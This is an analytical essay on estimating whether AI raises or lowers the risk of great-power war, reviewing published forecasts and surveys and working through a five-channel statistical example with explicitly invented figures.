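Most published forecasts of great-power war cover only the future the forecasters expect, in which AI is one influence among many. Other works focus on AI but list ways it could start a war without estimating how likely each one is. None of the works below compares the risk of great-power war with AI to the risk without it. Some allow for the possibility that AI reduces the risk, and their methods are useful for building a signed estimate, which is negative if AI lowers the risk on net.

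### Forecasts that do not separate out AI

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He gave no figures for a world without AI. He discussed AI mainly as a result of rivalry, since tension could push great powers to develop military AI and other dangerous weapons faster.

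Clare also built a numerical model of how great-power conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe. He left out the effects of tension short of war because he was too unsure of them. Tension could make cooperation harder, but it could also speed up the development of defences. Leaving an effect out has the same result as setting it to zero, so a forecaster who is unsure whether an effect raises or lowers the risk does better to include it with a wide range.

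Clare later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, which puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. One of its inputs is the historical frequency of such wars, adjusted for the possibility that they have become rarer. This gave a 22% chance of a conflict on the scale of a third world war by 2050, and 45% by 2100. The one-in-three estimate also covers smaller wars and reflects Russia's invasion of Ukraine and worse relations between the United States and China, so the gap between it and 22% is not an estimate of AI's share of the risk.

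Clare writes that fear of a rival's future advantages from AI could increase the risk, but cooperation on AI could help reduce it. His one-in-three figure is compatible with AI either raising the risk by five percentage points or lowering it by five.

In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), professional forecasters from Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. They also gave a 19% chance of a deadly air or naval incident between the two countries' forces before 2028. But nobody asked them how the chance of an incident would change if either country adopted the technology, so the forecasts give no estimate of AI's effect.

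Even the adoption forecasts are hard to use, because they cover only adoption that becomes public by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of adopting neural networks and the United States 60%, but put the chance of that adoption becoming public at 15% for China and 35% for the United States. Multiplying these gives 10.5% for China and 21% for the United States, so the country considered less likely to adopt gets the higher forecast.

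Some of these forecasters thought technology could reduce the risk. Better tracking and long-distance monitoring might let the two countries' forces stay further apart. Drones might also reduce the number of deadly incidents, since shooting one down kills nobody. But that reduction would come partly from counting only deadly incidents, and a government could still retaliate for a lost drone.

### What experts said about AI in nuclear command

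*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct estimate. It surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 1%.

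For events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the researchers asked only for conditional forecasts, which do not isolate the event's causal effect. For policies, they told participants to count only the policy's causal effect.

Under one of the policies, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and would agree not to use high-risk systems there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Among the experts, 78% thought it would lower the risk and 22% that it would make no difference. No expert or superforecaster thought it would raise the risk.

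Participants were free to answer otherwise, and on other questions they did. For example, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would be more dangerous. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, because the shock might make governments more careful.

The agreement about AI is therefore real, but it concerns only the high-risk uses that the policy would stop. Stopping dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command could lower the risk even if AI as a whole makes war less likely. The policy would also require five rivals to cooperate, which might build trust regardless of the subject.

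The outcome also differs from great-power war, because it includes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and excludes a conventional war between the United States and China. A question about missile submarines becoming easier to detect is more relevant to AI's wider effects. The median participant would not change their forecast if that happened, and those who would change it disagreed about whether to raise or lower it.

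### Six ways to war and none to peace

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND address AI directly in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which they wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and RAND has summarized. They write that AI could give a state advantages that tempt it to attack, or frighten its rival into attacking before those advantages arrive. It could reduce what a state would lose by attacking, or cause so much social upheaval that leaders look for a distraction abroad. It could also take military action that nobody intended, or give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

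The four researchers consider these scenarios unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards. This is reassuring about the size of the danger, but it still doesn't allow for AI reducing the risk. Most of these restraints would exist without AI, so they can bring its effect on the risk close to zero but not below it.

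An estimate that allows for AI either raising or lowering the risk would also consider the peaceful counterpart of each danger. AI that makes attacking easier might also make defending easier, and software that advises leaders might help them avoid a war. These benefits may or may not be as large as the dangers, but an estimate that leaves them out cannot show that AI lowers the risk.

Kempkey and colleagues come closer to a calculation. They ask whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely as AI advances, and they break one route into steps:

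risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail

They conclude that an increase in smaller wars would be likely to raise the risk, using a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. They warn that the word expresses confidence that the risk would rise, not how much it would rise, so it could describe an increase of a tenth of a percentage point or of ten points. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war, and they compare more small wars with fewer in a world where AI advances either way.

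Their formula could still estimate whether AI raises or lowers the risk, and by how much, if someone ran it twice, with AI and without it. Suppose that, without AI, great powers join opposite sides in 20% of smaller wars, 10% of those cases escalate, and efforts to calm the crisis fail 10% of the time. The chance that a smaller war becomes a great-power war is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%. If AI raises involvement to 25% and escalation to 12%, the chance rises to 0.3%. But if AI also helps governments manage crises, so that their efforts fail only 6% of the time, the chance falls to 0.18%, which is lower than without AI. Kempkey and colleagues mention that such crisis-management technology could limit the danger.

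Two other works are better models for a list of effects. Horowitz gives arguments in both directions, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war* examines how very rapid AI progress would affect each of the standard explanations for war. Such progress might, for instance, create new disputes over things that states cannot divide, or make events so hard to follow that leaders act less rationally. A list that starts from the causes of war instead of the dangers of AI can also include benefits.

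### Should forecasters presume that AI raises the risk?

With so little direct evidence, a forecaster might reasonably start by presuming that AI makes war more likely. One argument is that armed forces can install new software in months, while governments may take years to agree on safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, 18 years after the first use of nuclear weapons and only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown the need for it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that even current AI could speed up escalation, amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

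Power shifts provide another argument, since a technology that quickly changes what each government could gain by fighting can create a commitment problem.

Many of AI's benefits also require governments to cooperate, while one government can do harm alone. Suppose the United States and China each have a 60% chance of using military AI with restraint, and that their choices are independent. The chance that both do so is 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one does not. In this example, a harm that either country can cause through recklessness is more likely than a benefit that requires restraint from both.

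The risk also has more room to rise than to fall. If it were 10% without AI, AI could lower it by at most 10 percentage points but raise it by up to 90.

These are good reasons to expect AI to raise the risk of war on average, but they do not rule out that it lowers the risk. Faster detection can give leaders more time, and a shift in power can favour defenders. Some dangers, such as an arms race, require at least two governments, but a single government can gain some of the benefits without cooperation. For example, it can use AI to discover that a rival is not preparing to attack, or that a war would cost more than it had thought.

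A broader argument is that great-power peace since 1945 is a fragile success, so any large change is more likely to damage it than improve it. The strength of this argument depends on how safe the world is without AI. Clare acknowledges in his profile for 80,000 Hours that the long peace may owe something to luck. If it does, the world without AI is more dangerous than it looks, and there is more risk for AI to remove.

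A forecaster who assumes AI raises the risk of war should consider how researchers choose their subjects. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most of the emerging literature on AI and war pays more attention to risks and ethics than to advantages in bargaining. A Brookings commentary deliberately considers only how AI might increase the risk of war. That is a legitimate choice for one article, but if most authors make it, a forecaster who counts published arguments will find far more that AI raises the risk than that AI lowers it.

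News coverage has a similar slant. Journalists can report it when AI seems to bring two countries close to war, as Biddle (2026) does in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, but they may have nothing to report when AI corrects a misjudgement before a crisis begins. AI Frontiers reports that fear of AI in nuclear decisions helped move the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' symbol of global danger, to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever. The clock combines all dangers into a single reading, so it cannot show how much AI adds or whether AI offsets any of the others.

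Researchers may have good reasons to concentrate on dangers, since people can prevent only the dangers that somebody has noticed. But the length of the list of dangers is poor evidence about the net effect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own survey, where most of the policies were the kind that sceptics of nuclear weapons favour and few involved strengthening arsenals.

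The severity of war does not justify the presumption, because governments can allow for it when they decide how to act. A government can demand strong evidence before it connects AI to a missile-warning system, or act on a 20% chance of serious harm. If forecasters have already raised their estimate to be safe, the government may add its own margin of safety without realising that it is being cautious twice.

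Raising the estimate also makes sense only if everyone knows which choice is cautious. If AI analysis of satellite photographs prevents misjudgements, banning it would be reckless. A government can learn this only from an estimate that could show AI lowering the risk.

### An example with five channels

A forecaster first has to choose the comparison world, the period and the kind of war to estimate. Suppose that in the comparison world AI stops improving after December 2026, and that the period is 2027 to 2046. War means direct fighting between at least two of the United States, China and Russia, with 1,000 or more battle deaths in a year. The forecaster puts the risk of such a war in the comparison world at 15%.

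The next step is to list the ways further AI progress could change that risk and to give each a mean and a standard deviation. The mean is the effect the forecaster expects on average, and the standard deviation measures the forecaster's uncertainty about that effect. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true effect has about a two-thirds chance of lying within one standard deviation of the mean. The figures below are invented and are in percentage points.

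| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shifts | +2 | 2 | 16% |
| Tracking of nuclear forces | +0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Early warning | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Intelligence | −0.5 | 1 | 69% |
| Verification | −0.5 | 1 | 69% |

Every range includes both increases and decreases in risk. For example, the forecaster expects power shifts to add to the risk but allows a 16% chance that they reduce it, perhaps because AI strengthens defenders. The mean for early warning is zero because the forecaster thinks the benefit of fewer false alarms roughly offsets the harm of too much trust in machines. The figure for verification already accounts for the possibility that rivals never reach an agreement.

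Before adding the channels' probabilities together, the forecaster has to check that the same war isn't counted twice. Two of the six pathways that RAND summarises, a strong state attacking because it has gained an advantage and a weaker one attacking to prevent this, can arise from the same shift in power. A forecaster who adds their full probabilities will count twice any future in which each pathway alone would be enough to start a war by 2046. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI capabilities underlies several of their pathways and could be counted more than once.

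In the example, the forecaster could count fear of losing nuclear weapons under both power shifts and tracking. If that fear accounted for 0.4 points of the effect of power shifts, and the forecaster counted those points again under tracking, the total would be 0.4 points too high. The forecaster could avoid this by adding the channels one at a time and counting only the effects that earlier channels didn't include. They would first estimate the risk with power shifts alone, then estimate how much adding better tracking would change it, and so on.

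The survey by Williams and colleagues shows how much separate estimates of policies' effects can differ from a combined estimate. The median expert thought that each of six policies would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by between 9% and 25%. Adding those cuts gives 94%, while applying each cut to the risk left by the others gives a more sensible 65%. But when asked about all six policies together, the median expert expected a cut of only 50%, which suggests that the policies overlap.

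Superforecasters, by contrast, expected the six policies together to cut the risk by 42%, more than the roughly 36% implied by combining their separate estimates. This gap may mean little, because medians do not combine exactly, but policies can also reinforce each other. A forecaster therefore needs to ask about the combined effect instead of assuming that overlap always reduces it.

Once the channels no longer overlap, their means can simply be added:

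2 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1.5 points

Standard deviations do not add in this way, because an error in one channel may offset an error in another. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that sum:

√(2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √8 ≈ 2.8 points

About 30% of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation lies below zero. The forecaster can therefore report about a 30% chance that further AI progress lowers the risk of war compared with a freeze. On average, the forecaster estimates that progress raises the risk from 15% to 16.5%, with a 90% range for the effect of −3.2 to +6.2 percentage points.

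That 30% measures the forecaster's doubt about the direction of the effect, not the share of possible futures in which AI prevents a war.

All three numbers are necessary. A mean of +0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.28 would also leave a 30% chance of a negative effect, though the expected effect would be a tenth as large. On the scale that Kempkey and colleagues use, both results would make it "likely" that AI raises the risk.

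The example also shows that settling the effect of power shifts would change the answer more than settling any other channel, because power shifts account for half of the 8 under the square root. If researchers found that the effect was exactly +2, the standard deviation of the total would fall to 2 and the chance of a negative total to 23%. If they found that it was zero, the mean of the total would become −0.5 and the chance of a negative total would rise to 60%.

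The normal distribution is only an approximation, since AI cannot remove more risk than there is. With a 15% risk in the comparison world, the distribution gives almost no probability to impossible reductions. If that risk were only 2%, the distribution would give them a probability of about 11%, and it would be better to estimate proportional changes, such as a halving or doubling of the risk.

If several forecasters take part, each should estimate the risk in both worlds and subtract one estimate from the other before anyone combines the answers. In the nuclear survey, a 20% cut in a 5% risk would be one percentage point, but the median of each expert's reduction for the AI policy was half a point. The two figures can differ because the median of individual differences need not equal the difference between the medians.

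### When the errors are related

The channels may not be independent. If relations between the great powers turn out worse than the forecaster expects, power shifts will look more threatening, governments will share less information and verification will be harder, so every channel will be worse than expected. The forecaster's errors across channels would then be positively correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means they always move together in proportion.

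Some errors could instead be negatively correlated and offset each other. If sensors improve faster than expected, they will expose more hidden missiles, which makes tracking more dangerous, but they will also correct more misjudgements, which makes intelligence more useful.

| How the errors are related | Standard deviation of the total | 90% range | Chance that AI lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
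| Independent | 2.8 | −3.2 to +6.2 | 30% |
| Tracking and intelligence correlated at −0.8 | 2.5 | −2.7 to +5.7 | 28% |
| Every pair correlated at 0.3 | 4.0 | −5.2 to +8.2 | 36% |
| Every pair correlated at 1 | 6.0 | −8.4 to +11.4 | 40% |

The mean is +1.5 in every row. Correlation changes only the spread, and when the mean is positive, a wider spread makes a negative effect more likely. Bad relations and fast AI progress are likely to affect several channels at once, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes the channels are independent would usually be too confident about the sign of the effect.

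The third row is probably a better guide than the first for a problem like this, though nobody has the data to calculate the correlations. One practical method is to imagine a few complete futures, such as a hostile race or a period of improving relations, and estimate all five channels in each. The correlations then follow from the forecaster's descriptions, so nobody has to guess them directly.

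### What happens if negative answers are forbidden

Researchers can rule out negative answers without intending to. They might ask how much AI will raise the risk of war and offer a scale from 0 to 10 points. Someone who expects AI to lower the risk would have to choose zero. Or an analyst might discard a negative answer, assuming that the respondent misunderstood the question.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether AI raises or lowers the risk, and describes this with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Discarding the negative half raises the mean to +1.6 points, the average of the positive half. Setting the negative values to zero instead raises the mean to +0.8 points, because half of the distribution still averages 1.6 and the other half is zero.

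This bias grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the two figures would be +3.2 and +1.6, so AI would appear more dangerous even though the evidence still favours neither direction.

The result also depends on when the analyst applies the rule. In the five-channel example, setting negative totals to zero after adding the independent channels would raise the mean from +1.5 to about +2.0. Setting negative values to zero in each channel before adding them would raise it to about +3.7, because one channel's possible benefits could no longer offset another's harm. Listing only dangers has much the same effect.

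Setting negative values to zero can even reverse the sign of the estimate for a single channel. The forecaster expects better intelligence to change the risk by −0.5 points, but under this rule the mean becomes +0.2. A government that relied on the second figure might ban AI from intelligence analysis to make war less likely, although the forecaster's original estimate implies that the ban would raise the risk by half a point.

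A better questionnaire would ask for the risk of war in the expected world and in the comparison world, and the researchers would then subtract one from the other. Participants who think AI lowers the risk could say so without having to object to the question. The researchers should also check the answers for consistency, since even careful people make mistakes with probabilities. They can reasonably exclude inconsistent answers, whether they imply that AI raises or lowers the risk. In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues dropped at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted the participant's other answers or written reasons.
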